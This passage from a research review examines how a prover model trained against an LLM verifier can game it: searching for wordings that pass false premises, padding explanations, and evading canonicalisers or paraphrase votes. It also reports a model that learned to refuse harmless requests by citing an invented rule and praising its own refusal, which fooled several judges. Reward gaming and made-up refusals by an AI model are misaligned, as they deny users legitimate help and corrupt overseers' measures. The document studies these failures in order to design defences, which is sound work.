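For training to reinforce a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the model's other answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts it less often, its average advantage is negative and training makes it rarer. The one failed prediction probably failed because the judge accepted the favoured pattern only slightly more often than the model's average answer (30% versus 26%), which left training almost nothing to reinforce.

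The average rises as an exploit spreads, so once one pattern fills most of each group, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time it had a higher false-acceptance rate than the first. Training thus began with the pattern that earned rewards soonest and could then move towards the one the judge accepted most reliably, as long as the model still produced it. A prover that starts with a moderately successful wording could improve on it in the same way.

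### A prover with a false conclusion to defend

The following is an inference from these results, since Lyu and colleagues did not train a model to argue for assigned conclusions. The hardest case is a prover assigned a false conclusion. No valid argument from true premises can reach that conclusion, so an honest prover receives no reward and every acceptance is an error by the verifier. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the probability of a correct output is zero, and the objective reduces to the probability of a false acceptance.

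Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of the prover's arguments for such a conclusion. The selection formula from the discussion of search gives a group of eight about a 15% chance of containing at least one accepted argument. In the other 85% of groups, every argument fails, so all the advantages are zero and the prover learns nothing. When a group contains an accepted argument, it is usually the only one, and its advantage is the full 2.47.

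A wording that passes 10% of the time would gain ground here, because it does five times better than average. If the conclusion were true and honest arguments for it passed 60% of the time, the same wording would lose ground. Adding true conclusions to the training set wouldn't change the advantages on the false ones, because GRPO compares arguments only with others for the same conclusion. (Honest habits learned on the true ones might still carry over, since one network writes both.)

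The inference depends on the system, rather than the prover, choosing the conclusion. Entailer requires its prover to generate a proof for every answer option, including the wrong ones. A prover that can pick its own answer can earn the reward by proving the correct one, and it gains little from exploiting the verifier on questions it finds easy.

### Judges that reason before they score

A verifier that thinks before answering might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested such judges on general requests such as essay writing. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used those judges to train models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

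Models trained against judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned nearly the maximum from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained against judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning before scoring earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, which looked like real improvement.

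When the researchers read the outputs, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against a reasoning judge with 4 billion, had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule that forbade the request and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. This fooled all three judges the team examined: the small one used in training, gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1, which scored the model's answers on a public benchmark. On the benchmark's creative writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick did not stop it from working.

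A weaker model learned to exploit two stronger judges that it had never trained against. This seems to depend on how closely the training judge resembles its target. The training judges that led to this result had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the models trained against them fooled only their own judge. A prover might therefore be able to practise on an imitation of a verifier, particularly if the verifier's reasoning is available to copy.

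The gains were slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapid, so the unseeded controls of Lyu and colleagues, which ended at 300 steps, may have stopped too early to show similar gains. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, and newer judges may recognise an invented rule more easily.

### Exploits made of ordinary sentences

The exploits described so far were empty strings or refusals, which don't resemble plausible false premises. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer case. The verifier judged medical and scientific answers against a checklist, giving a yes-or-no verdict on each item. A panel of three stronger models judged the same items, but its verdicts were not used in training.

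Every 25 steps, the team took the items for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The answers were ordinary prose. In 29% of the wrongly credited cases, the verifier matched the text too loosely, for example by accepting a related but different concept. This is like accepting "copper responds to magnetic fields" as meaning "copper is magnetic". In most other cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of an item's requirements, or treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. During training, the model's answers triggered more of the mistakes the verifier already made, but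 the mix hardly changed and no new kinds appeared.

About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it tested whether the content was true, so the experiment is more informative about loose matching than about false acceptance. The panel can also be wrong, and each setting had only one training run.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) bears more directly on the effect of wording. It reports that models trained on scores for each reasoning step reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and it attributes about 43% of the gain in score to style. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that models that score reasoning steps can give too much credit to plausible but incorrect steps, which is a likely source of such gains.

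*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found that the type of error matters. The researchers trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program's rules were fully known, so the researchers could compute which factors had decided each case. One verifier checked only whether the factors an explanation cited were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Models trained against it added irrelevant factors to their explanations. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

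Random errors in reading which factors an explanation cited slowed learning but gave the models nothing to exploit. A verifier's sensitivity to wording is more like the padding flaw. The clinical study by Chandak and colleagues suggests that a model asked the same question again mostly gives the same verdict. A wording that passed once will therefore probably pass again, and training can reinforce it.

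One of the verifiers in this experiment was a language model, and training against it went about as well as training on the exact score. This is evidence against the idea that a prover will exploit any language model verifier. But this verifier only had to identify which factors an explanation cited, a much narrower task than deciding whether a claim about the world is true.

### From whole answers to single premises

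A premise check is less exposed to some of these exploits because a system can require each premise to be one declarative sentence. This rules out lone symbols and leaves little room for an invented policy followed by self-praise. The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also compared answers with a reference, which a claim-only check doesn't have.

A prover, however, needs no planted examples to produce fluent rewordings. The empty patterns were so rare in the untrained model that their exposure was close to zero, but any language model varies its sentences. The prover would have to learn a habit that works across many premises, such as a rhetorical style. In the fact-checking experiment by Leite and colleagues, the most successful style got 38% of false FEVER claims past a small verifier that had the evidence. If a prover used that style in 2% of its arguments, and the same rate applied,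 it would earn about 1.9 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.38). That is about the lowest exposure at which a pattern took over in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because that level is specific to their training settings and a stronger verifier would accept fewer of the claims.

Training may also teach a model an exploit that involves no falsehood. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, rewarded a model for every sentence of its reasoning that a checker found faithful to a source text. They had to guard against correct sentences that added no information. In *ScalePRM* (2025), where judges graded solutions step by step, some models learned to inflate the number of steps. Padding is the easier exploit when the reward grows with the number of accepted sentences. It doesn't help a prover that has to establish a false conclusion, because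 true sentences alone can't validly support one.

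## Rewriting premises into a standard form before checking them

A prover can search for a favourable wording, or learn one in training, only if the verifier judges the prover's own sentence. An operator can prevent this by having a program or model, called the canonicaliser, rewrite each premise into a standard wording (its canonical form) and showing the verifier only that form. If "copper is magnetic", "copper is a magnetic metal" and "copper sticks to magnets" all become "magnets attract copper", they get the same verdict, and the prover gains nothing by choosing among them.

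Fact-checkers already do something similar. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) introduced claim normalisation, which condenses a rambling social media post into one checkable sentence. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, includes it among the uses of language models. Claim normalisation is meant to save fact-checkers time and help them recognise repeated claims, which is much easier than resisting an author who adapts to the check.

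### What the prover loses

In the earlier example, the verifier accepted each wording of a false premise with probability 0.02, so a prover with 50 wordings had a 64% chance of success. If the canonicaliser reduces those 50 wordings to three forms, the verifier makes only three separate judgements, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. The last column below is for a prover with ten arguments for its conclusion, each with a different false premise, assuming that the verifier's errors are independent.

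| Forms of each premise that reach the verifier | One false premise passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 6% | 45% |
| 1 | 2% | 18% |

Even a perfect canonicaliser leaves the prover free to choose what to claim, which is why the last column still shows 18%.

The verifier can also be wrong about the canonical form. If it gives "magnets attract copper" a score of 0.85, every wording of that claim passes, including plain ones it used to reject. The prover no longer needs to search for a wording that passes, and training would reward it for stating the falsehood in any wording. But an operator who finds the mistake can correct it for all wordings at once by storing the right verdict for the canonical form.

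*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much a perfect canonicaliser would help. It tested models on subtly false versions of 50 mathematical theorems, made, for example, by dropping a condition. The models judged each false statement in its standard form and in several rewordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every version of 86% of the false statements, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 82%. A prover could use at least one version of the remaining 14% for Sonnet and 18% for Haiku.

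Sonnet accepted at least one rewording of 6.7% of the false statements it rejected in standard form, and Haiku did so for 14.6%. Counting all wordings, a prover could have used 14% of the false statements with Sonnet and 18% with Haiku. If both sets of figures cover the same rewordings, Sonnet must have accepted about 8% of the false statements in standard form and Haiku about 4%. Perfectly converting every premise to standard form would then have cut the usable share from 14% to 8% for Sonnet and from 18% to 4% for Haiku. With only 50 statements, each difference amounts to a few cases. Nobody searched for rewordings that would pass, so converting premises could help more against a prover that does search.

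### One text for both checks

The entailment check must use the same canonical text as the premise check. Suppose the prover writes "copper reacts to magnets" and the canonicaliser changes this to "magnets have some effect on copper", which the premise check correctly accepts. If the entailment check then uses the prover's original sentence with the conclusion "a magnet attracts a penny", it may interpret "reacts" as "is attracted" and accept the step. The argument would then depend on the claim that magnets attract copper, which the premise check never tested. If given the canonical sentence instead, the entailment check is much more likely to reject the step because "some effect" doesn't imply attraction.

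The conclusion also needs to be rewritten into the standard form. The rewriting step might soften "a magnet attracts a penny" to "a magnet affects a penny", and the argument would then be sound but prove a different claim. The system should report the rewritten conclusion as its answer, or reject the argument if that conclusion no longer answers the question.

Rewriting each sentence separately can also produce results that don't fit together. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 translate reasoning problems into logic for a solver, before and after small rewordings that kept the meaning. Accuracy fell by an average of about 27 percentage points when pronouns or indirect descriptions replaced explicit names. It fell by about 22 points with synonyms, 13 with changes in part of speech and 11 with changes in sentence structure.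 This happened mainly because GPT-4 gave one concept several symbols, such as one for "student" and another for "the pupil", so the solver could no longer connect the sentences.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues have the model keep a table during translation that links every expression for a concept to a single symbol, and they report consistent gains in accuracy. A premise check could use one such table for the whole argument, but the table has to be correct. An entry that gives two concepts the same symbol, for example by treating "reacts to" and "is attracted by" as the same relation, would build the prover's equivocation into the standard form and let invalid arguments through. A prover would look for wordings that produce such entries. Splitting one concept across two symbols is also an error, since it makes valid arguments fail and so reduces completeness.

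### Choosing a standard form

The options differ in how much freedom they leave in the canonical text:

| Standard form | What it fixes | What it leaves open or cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence, rewritten freely by a language model | Padding, tone, unclear references | It can express anything, but nothing forces two wordings into the same sentence |
| Subject, relation, object and modifiers | Word order, and where dates, quantities and "not" go | Links between claims, such as "because" or "unless"; the relation can still be any phrase |
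| A few sentence patterns, read by a fixed program | "All", "some", "no" and "not" | Causes, times and comparisons, unless they are buried inside a term |
| Formal logic | The whole logical structure | Loose generalisations such as "birds fly", without extra machinery; what the symbols mean |

Free rewriting is the easiest method to add to an existing system. The best measurement of its value comes from citation checking, where the task is to decide whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rewrite such sentences in three steps. The model cut whatever the citation was not meant to support, made "the study" the grammatical subject, and joined the remaining claims with "and". The paper compared these rewrites with the original sentences and with human annotators' rewrites.

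Nine small classifiers trained for the task had an average macro F1 of 0.449 on raw sentences, 0.468 on automatic rewrites and 0.503 on human rewrites. Macro F1 gives each of the three possible verdicts equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. The automatic rewrites achieved about a third of the improvement that the human rewrites did. For nine large language models acting as classifiers, the automatic rewrites were not significantly better than the raw sentences, but the human rewrites were still better than the automatic ones.

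Rewriting helped the search for evidence far more. When a language model searched the cited paper, it found 64% of the relevant sentences using the rewritten claim and 50% using the raw one. A claim-only premise check has no search step, so it would miss most of this benefit. A verifier that retrieves evidence could gain more, especially since persuasive rewording badly disrupted retrieval in the experiment by Leite and colleagues.

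He and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary citations and did not test whether several wordings of one claim led to the same rewrite. Even human fact-checkers don't always agree on one form. Pramov, Ma and Patel (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, found two copies of one post with different human normalisations in a competition dataset. One says only that Mike Pence changed his Twitter banner to a picture of Biden and Harris, while the other adds that he unfollowed the president, a separate claim that could be false by itself. Sundriyal and colleagues had already warned that a single standard is hard to establish because fact-checking organisations follow different editorial norms.

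Splitting a premise into subject, relation, object and modifiers removes more of the variation in wording. "Magnets attract copper" and "copper is attracted by magnets" become the same record if the canonicaliser also fixes which side comes first. A specialised extractor such as AtomEval's does this fairly reliably. But "attracts", "draws" and "pulls on" remain three relations unless the canonicaliser has to choose from a list of allowed relations.

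A stricter standard form allows only a few sentence patterns. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote every sentence as "all X are Y", "no X are Y", "some X are Y" or "some X are not Y". A fixed program then looked up whether that combination was valid. On the English validity test, the system made no errors, while a language model judging the arguments directly was right 98.4% of the time.

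Accuracy depended on the notation. In an initial comparison on English data, it was 92.1% on the raw text and 99.0% with the four patterns. First-order logic, the standard notation with variables and quantifiers, gave 96.9%, and a predicate–argument notation gave 77.5%, well below the raw text. Syllogisms are an ideal case for the four patterns, which come from the theory of syllogisms. But a comparison such as "Copper is less magnetic than nickel" fits only if "less magnetic than nickel" becomes the Y term, and then the program can't reason about the comparison.

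### Translation into logic

Formal logic has the strictest syntax, but a model still has to translate ordinary sentences into it. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) tested how stable this translation is for mathematics, using Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They wrote 60 fixed rewording rules that preserve meaning and applied them to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 Olympiad problems. Four OpenAI models each translated the original and reworded statements, and a program tried to prove each pair of translations equivalent.

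The translations matched in 19% to 50% of pairs for the undergraduate theorems, depending on the model, and in 45% to 56% for the Olympiad problems. Replacing "if … then" with "whenever" produced the lowest match rate for the undergraduate theorems, at 25% of pairs. For the Olympiad problems, about 5% of pairs matched after a concept was renamed.

These percentages conflict with the paper's appendix. The paper counts a pair as a mismatch if either translation fails to compile (Lean rejects it as malformed), but the appendix reports that both translations compiled in only 7% to 21% of pairs, so no match rate could be above 21%. The reported rates may describe only a subset of pairs, or the real agreement may be lower than reported.

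The number of failures is less clear than their cause, which was usually invalid code, such as the name of a library definition that doesn't exist. When both translations compiled, they were mostly equivalent. A premise check built this way would reject a premise if its translation failed, so it would reject many good premises because of their wording, such as the use of "whenever". For soundness, rejecting a good premise is better than accepting a false one, but these rejections would make the system hard to use.

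Logic also lets a theorem prover recognise two differently structured formulas as equivalent and merge them into one form. According to *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), this requires either a fixed set of predicate names or a step that aligns them. A model then has to decide whether "magnetic" and "attracted by magnets" should share a name, so the problem of comparing wordings remains.

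### When rewriting changes the claim

A canonicaliser that rewords sentences can accidentally change their meaning. Thomas and Thomas found such errors in their own dataset, for which GPT-4o had reworded theorems in up to eight ways, one of which was to vary logical connectives such as "if". Two annotators examined 15 rewordings of this kind and found seven (47%) wrong because GPT-4o had turned a one-way statement into an "if and only if". For example, a number that divides two others also divides their sum, but the reverse is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1.

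The 47% comes from a small sample of one particularly difficult kind of rewording. In the full set of 366 items, Thomas and Thomas flagged only 11. They looked for rewordings that at least six of nine models got wrong after getting the original right. This detects only errors that change whether the statement is true. In a separate test with planted errors, the method found all eight that changed whether the statement was true and missed one that didn't.

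A canonicaliser that turns a true theorem into a false one reduces completeness, because the verifier will probably reject the result. Turning a false premise into a true one threatens soundness. Suppose a prover submits "a number divides a sum exactly when it divides both parts", which is false, and the canonicaliser rewrites it as "a number that divides both parts divides their sum", which is true. The verifier then correctly answers "true" to a claim that the prover did not make.

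The harm from a repair depends on which text the system uses next. If it attaches the "true" verdict to the prover's original sentence, it has accepted a false premise, and the entailment check may derive a false conclusion from it. If the entailment check uses the repaired sentence instead, the false conclusion no longer follows. Using the same text for both checks therefore removes most of the danger.

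During training, a prover that writes a false premise still receives its reward if the canonicaliser corrects the premise, the repaired argument passes and the conclusion is true. The reward therefore does nothing to discourage such premises. A system that stores accepted premises for later use could also spread the error if it saved the original wording.

Some canonicalisers are designed to repair arguments. For one multilingual test, Muhamad and colleagues instructed Gemini to count the terms in a syllogism and, where needed, replace some until each appeared in exactly two sentences. One worked example changes the Portuguese conclusion "birds are not cats" to "no birds are domestic animals". The repairs compensated for translation, which had merged some terms in the test data. In one French item, "dog" and "canine" had both become "chien", which left a valid argument with two terms instead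 of three. The system reached 100% accuracy on this test. With an untrusted prover, however, the same instructions would make the canonicaliser repair the prover's argument. For another test, the team's instructions forbade any repair.

The first step used by He and colleagues deletes content that the citation is not meant to support, which is sensible for citations. If a canonicaliser applied a similar rule to premises, it might delete the false part and pass the rest to the verifier, which can have the same effect as correcting the premise.

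Muhamad and colleagues also give examples in which the system built its canonical form from the wrong sentences. These come from a harder multilingual test that hid the argument among irrelevant statements, where accuracy fell to 90.6%. In a French item, Gemini selected "some animals are made entirely of glass" instead of a premise the argument needed, so the program rejected a valid argument.

A Spanish item had the opposite error. One sentence said that every "vegetal" is edible and another that every carrot is a "verdura". The canonical form used "verdura" in both, which made the argument valid, while the benchmark labels it invalid. That label is debatable, since both words can mean "vegetable". Still, a prover would want a canonicaliser to merge terms in this way. An operator can avoid the selection errors by rewriting each submitted premise separately, so that the canonicaliser never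 has to pick which sentences to use, but it could still merge terms.

A similarity score is a poor safeguard against rewrites that change a claim's meaning. In one example from Sundriyal and colleagues, a social media post claimed that George Floyd and COVID-19 had never existed. A fine-tuned model normalised this to "George Floyd died of COVID-19". The result scored 90.33 for similarity to the fact-checkers' version, while a correct normalisation scored 90.98.

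### Vague phrases that survive rewriting

A canonicaliser can also fail by changing too little. "Copper reacts to magnets" is already a short, grammatical sentence, and each of the four standard forms can preserve its vague verb:

- **Plain sentence:** Copper reacts to magnets.
- **Parts:** copper / reacts to / magnets.
- **Sentence pattern:** All copper things are things that react to magnets.
- **Logic:** ReactsTo(copper, magnets).

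Using the same text for both checks gives little protection here, because "reacts to" can still be interpreted differently in each check. So when a language model judges entailment, leaving a vague phrase unchanged is more dangerous than repairing it. A formal solver would reject the argument unless the prover also gained acceptance for a premise connecting "reacts to" with "is attracted by".

The best fix is to give the canonicaliser a list of defined relations that includes "attracts", "repels" and "affects in some way" but leaves out "reacts to". It would then have to pick one reading before either check begins. This is close to the rewording Lewis recommended. Such a list is feasible for school science or access rules, but for questions on any topic it would have to be enormous, and many true premises couldn't be expressed with it.

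When the sentence gives no basis for a choice, the canonicaliser should return it to the prover. Current tools may choose anyway. Pramov and colleagues, for example, instructed their model to produce its best normalised claim even for ambiguous input, without indicating that it needed more context. That suits a competition scored on overlap with a human answer, but in a premise check it would hide ambiguity that the verifier needs to take into account.

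### Searching against the canonicaliser

If the canonicaliser is a language model, a prover can search for wordings that it handles badly. Suppose it converts 1% of the wordings of a false premise to a form that the verifier accepts and that still supports the false conclusion. By the selection formula, the prover then has a 39% chance of finding such a wording in 50 tries. This would remove most of the gain from reducing 50 wordings to three forms. Ordinary wordings produce only those three forms, but a prover would search for a wording that produces a fourth.

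Only some of the canonicaliser's mistakes count towards that 1%. Repairing a premise into an unrelated true statement doesn't help the prover if both checks read the repaired text. A translation that doesn't compile doesn't help either. The mistakes that do help are unresolved vague phrases, merged terms, and rewrites that keep the falsehood but state it in a form the verifier accepts. None of the error rates above measures these mistakes separately. The 47% consists of true statements that became false, and the Lean mismatches are mostly invalid code.

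A fixed program is harder to exploit than a model because it always treats the same string in the same way and an operator can inspect its rules. But in the system built by Muhamad and colleagues, a language model rewrites the premises before the fixed program reads them, so there is still a model that a prover could exploit. An operator could remove this model by requiring the prover to write in the permitted patterns and rejecting everything else. The prover would then have little control over sentence structure, but it would still choose the terms. Honest provers would also sometimes be unable to state a true premise in the permitted patterns.

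None of these studies tests canonicalisation against a prover that sees the verdicts and adapts its wording. Li and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues in the Lean experiment, chose their rewordings without regard to the result. Their results describe how translators handle typical rewordings, while a prover would keep only the wordings that led the verifier to accept a false premise.

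## Checking several wordings of the same premise

A canonicaliser gives the verifier one standard sentence, so one wrong verdict lets a false premise through. An operator can instead have a model write several paraphrases of the premise, ask the verifier about each, and combine the verdicts. If the prover has found an odd wording that gets "copper is magnetic" accepted, the verifier should still reject most ordinary paraphrases of it.

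The operator can average the truth scores, take a majority vote, or require every wording to pass. Averaging lets a few high scores outweigh several low ones. Scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40 average 0.64, so the premise would pass even though three of the five wordings fall below Entailer's threshold of 0.5.

### Who writes the paraphrases

The operator's own model has to write the paraphrases. If the prover supplied five wordings, it would search for five that pass, and the vote would only show that the search had worked. The prover also shouldn't be able to predict the paraphrases, or it could test sentences in private until it found one whose paraphrases pass.

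Even then, the paraphraser starts from the prover's sentence and may keep its vague verb or persuasive tone. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, define a condition under which this dependence disappears. Let T(· | x) be the distribution of paraphrases that the paraphraser writes for a sentence x. The paraphraser is "distributionally closed" if

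T(· | x′) = T(· | x)

for practically every paraphrase x′ that it can produce from x. In other words, paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same mix of sentences as paraphrasing the original. The prover then has no reason to prefer one of these wordings to another. But the condition covers only wordings that the paraphraser could have written itself, and a prover can submit stranger ones.

### What each voting rule costs

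Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of the wordings of a true premise and 10% of the wordings of a false one, and that its verdicts are independent. With five paraphrases, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | True premise accepted | False premise accepted | False premise accepted at least once in 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 95% | 10% | 99.5% |
| At least three of five | 99.9% | 0.9% | 35% |
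| At least four of five | 98% | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| All five | 77% | 0.001% | 0.05% |

A majority vote improves both soundness and completeness because the verifier is right about most wordings of both premises. Requiring a unanimous vote is much safer against false premises but rejects many true ones. Each true premise would pass 77% of the time, so an argument with three true premises would pass only 46% of the time (0.77³). Requiring four of five looks like a reasonable compromise under these assumptions.

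A unanimity rule rejects a true premise if even one faulty paraphrase makes it false. Xin and colleagues therefore describe their worst-case score, which uses the least favourable paraphrase, as robust but sensitive to low-quality paraphrases. Under a majority vote, paraphrases that accidentally correct a false premise count as votes for it.

Voting also makes it harder to give both checks the same text, because there are now five texts. Some paraphrases of "copper reacts to magnets" will express its weak, true reading and others its strong, false one. If the operator takes separate votes for the premise check and the entailment check, each could pass because of different paraphrases. The operator can prevent this by running both checks on each paraphrase and counting the paraphrase only if it passes both.

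### Submitting until a vote passes

The last column of the table assumes that the operator draws new paraphrases for every submission. Each submission then gives the prover another chance, so 50 submissions raise its chance of winning a majority vote from 0.9% to 35%, compared with 99.5% without voting. With voting, the prover needs 81 submissions for an even chance, instead of seven, but it will still succeed eventually if it keeps submitting.

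The operator could remove the gain from trying again by storing one verdict for each proposition or limiting how often a prover may submit it. Both measures require the system to recognise when two wordings make the same claim, which is the problem that canonical forms were supposed to solve. Storing verdicts by exact wording stops a prover from resubmitting the same sentence, but the prover can get around this by changing one word.

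*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) shows what a matching step might look like. The system combines several reasoning traces about one question, and prompts a model to group statements that make the same claim regardless of wording. Statements in a group must have the same entities, assertion and polarity (whether they affirm or deny). The model must keep a claim separate from its negation, and a general rule separate from its application to a particular case.

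A prover can exploit either kind of matching error. If the matcher fails to recognize 10% of resubmissions, the prover gets about five extra votes in 50 submissions, and its chance of success under the majority rule is about 5%. Wrongly grouping a false premise with a true one that has already passed could be worse, because the false premise is then accepted without a vote. Reusing a stored rejection is therefore safer than reusing a stored acceptance.

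An operator with a good matcher could also keep the individual verdicts and add them up across submissions. After 50 submissions of a false premise that passes in 10% of wordings, the total would be about 25 acceptances in 250 verdicts, far short of a majority. Further submissions would then make a majority less likely.

### Errors that every wording shares

The table's figures are correct only if the verdicts are independent. If the verifier has wrongly learned that copper is magnetic, it will probably accept every clear wording of that claim, and taking a vote across the wordings won't correct the error.

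Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, show how to separate errors that depend on a problem's wording from errors that persist across wordings. They give examples of models that all have 80% accuracy when tested on five paraphrases of each problem. One model is right on four of the five paraphrases of every problem, so a majority vote would correct all its errors. Another is right on every paraphrase of 80% of the problems and wrong on every paraphrase of the rest, so a majority vote would correct none of its errors.

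Their measure of paraphrastic consistency, PC, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the model's accuracy on the paraphrases of one problem, then

PC = average over problems of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

The model whose errors a vote would correct has a PC of 0.68, the lowest possible at 80% accuracy, while the model that a vote can't help has a PC of 1.

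Voting across wordings works best when the verifier's errors are spread across premises, which is also when a prover gains the most from searching over wordings. Voting does not correct the verifier's firm misconceptions, which a prover can use without any search. It can make a partial misconception worse, since a false premise that passes in 60% of wordings is accepted by a majority vote over five wordings 68% of the time.

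Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 everyday reasoning problems. No model they tested was both highly accurate and highly consistent, so some of the errors were the kind voting could correct. Consistency rose sharply with pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, but not with fine-tuning. This suggests that voting may correct fewer errors in models with more pretraining.

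Larger models may still make errors that persist across wordings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats when its answer to the same prompt is randomly sampled many times. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed as frequent or became more so. All four types of error detection in the study were less effective on the repeated errors. The study didn't test paraphrases, but a model with a firmly held misconception would probably repeat it across those too.

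The repeated errors often differed between models, and adding information from a second model's activations improved detection. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) uses two different models as jurors because models from the same family may agree on the same unsupported claims. Checking a premise with a model from a different family should therefore help more than checking a sixth paraphrase with the same model. It doesn't help with misconceptions that both models share, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages.

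Voting during training would change which false premises earn rewards. In a group of eight arguments, each relying on a false premise that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, the chance that it accepts at least one is 57% with a single wording and about 7% with a majority vote. A misconception that the verifier accepts in every wording would still earn a reward each time. The prover would therefore have less opportunity to learn odd wordings and more incentive to find false claims that the verifier accepts however they are worded.

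### Varying the instruction instead of the premise

An operator can reword the verifier's instruction instead of the premise. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using five language models as judges on 12 datasets. They kept the judged text fixed and used an original instruction and four paraphrases of it. For example, one instruction asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

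Repeated runs with the same instruction at a temperature close to zero had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement fell to 0.24 across reworded instructions, although the paper's breakdown by task averages 0.40. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

The team then combined the five judgements and compared the results with human scores. These are the correlations for the three datasets with public human ratings:

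| Dataset | Original instruction alone | Most common score | Average score | Score that more than half of the instructions gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Averaging improved on the original instruction every time, while taking the most common score did worse on two datasets. The last column probably overstates the benefit of consensus, because the method seems to drop cases where no score got more than half the votes. When the team used the average for those cases instead, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so a plain average was better on two datasets. A premise check can't drop difficult premises, but it can reject them, which makes it somewhat less complete.

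The gain may also be smaller for a premise check, which gives only yes-or-no verdicts. On yes-or-no tasks, the original instruction matched the consensus in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44.0% on tasks with a longer scale. The 94.7% is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that judgements on yes-or-no tasks were identical only 32% of the time, unless the 32% also counts disagreements between models. Those tasks asked about dialogue quality, and verdicts on that may vary for different reasons than verdicts about facts.

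Voting over instructions protects an operator from an unlucky choice of instruction. It protects less against a prover, because the prover's sentence stays the same under every instruction. If its wording misleads the verifier, the verifier may accept the false premise under all five instructions.

Subasic and colleagues note that their gains may come partly from judging each case several times, regardless of the instruction. They also trained a classifier to predict when the first judgement would match the consensus, which reduced the average number of calls from five to about two. The classifier missed about 15% of the cases that needed more judgements. That trade-off is reasonable in ordinary evaluation, but a prover could search for false premises that the verifier accepts at the first judgement and the classifier exempts from further checks.

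### Measured gains from rewording the question

*Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to varying the premise. It builds on self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, but spreads the samples over several paraphrases of the problem. This worked better than ordinary self-consistency on four mathematics benchmarks with three models. The gain was largest on problems that had at first seemed unsolvable for the model.

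Voting works well on mathematics problems because wrong answers can scatter over many different numbers, so the right answer can win with a minority of the samples. A premise has only two possible verdicts, so every error is a vote for the same wrong verdict, and the verifier has to judge more than half of the wordings correctly for the vote to be correct.

Xin and colleagues tested combining paraphrases on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers. It uses labelled examples to choose a threshold so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Their sets were up to four times smaller, and so more informative, than sets based on the models' raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the models' activations. The paraphrases mainly made the results more stable under rewording, which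 matters more than set size for a defence against provers.

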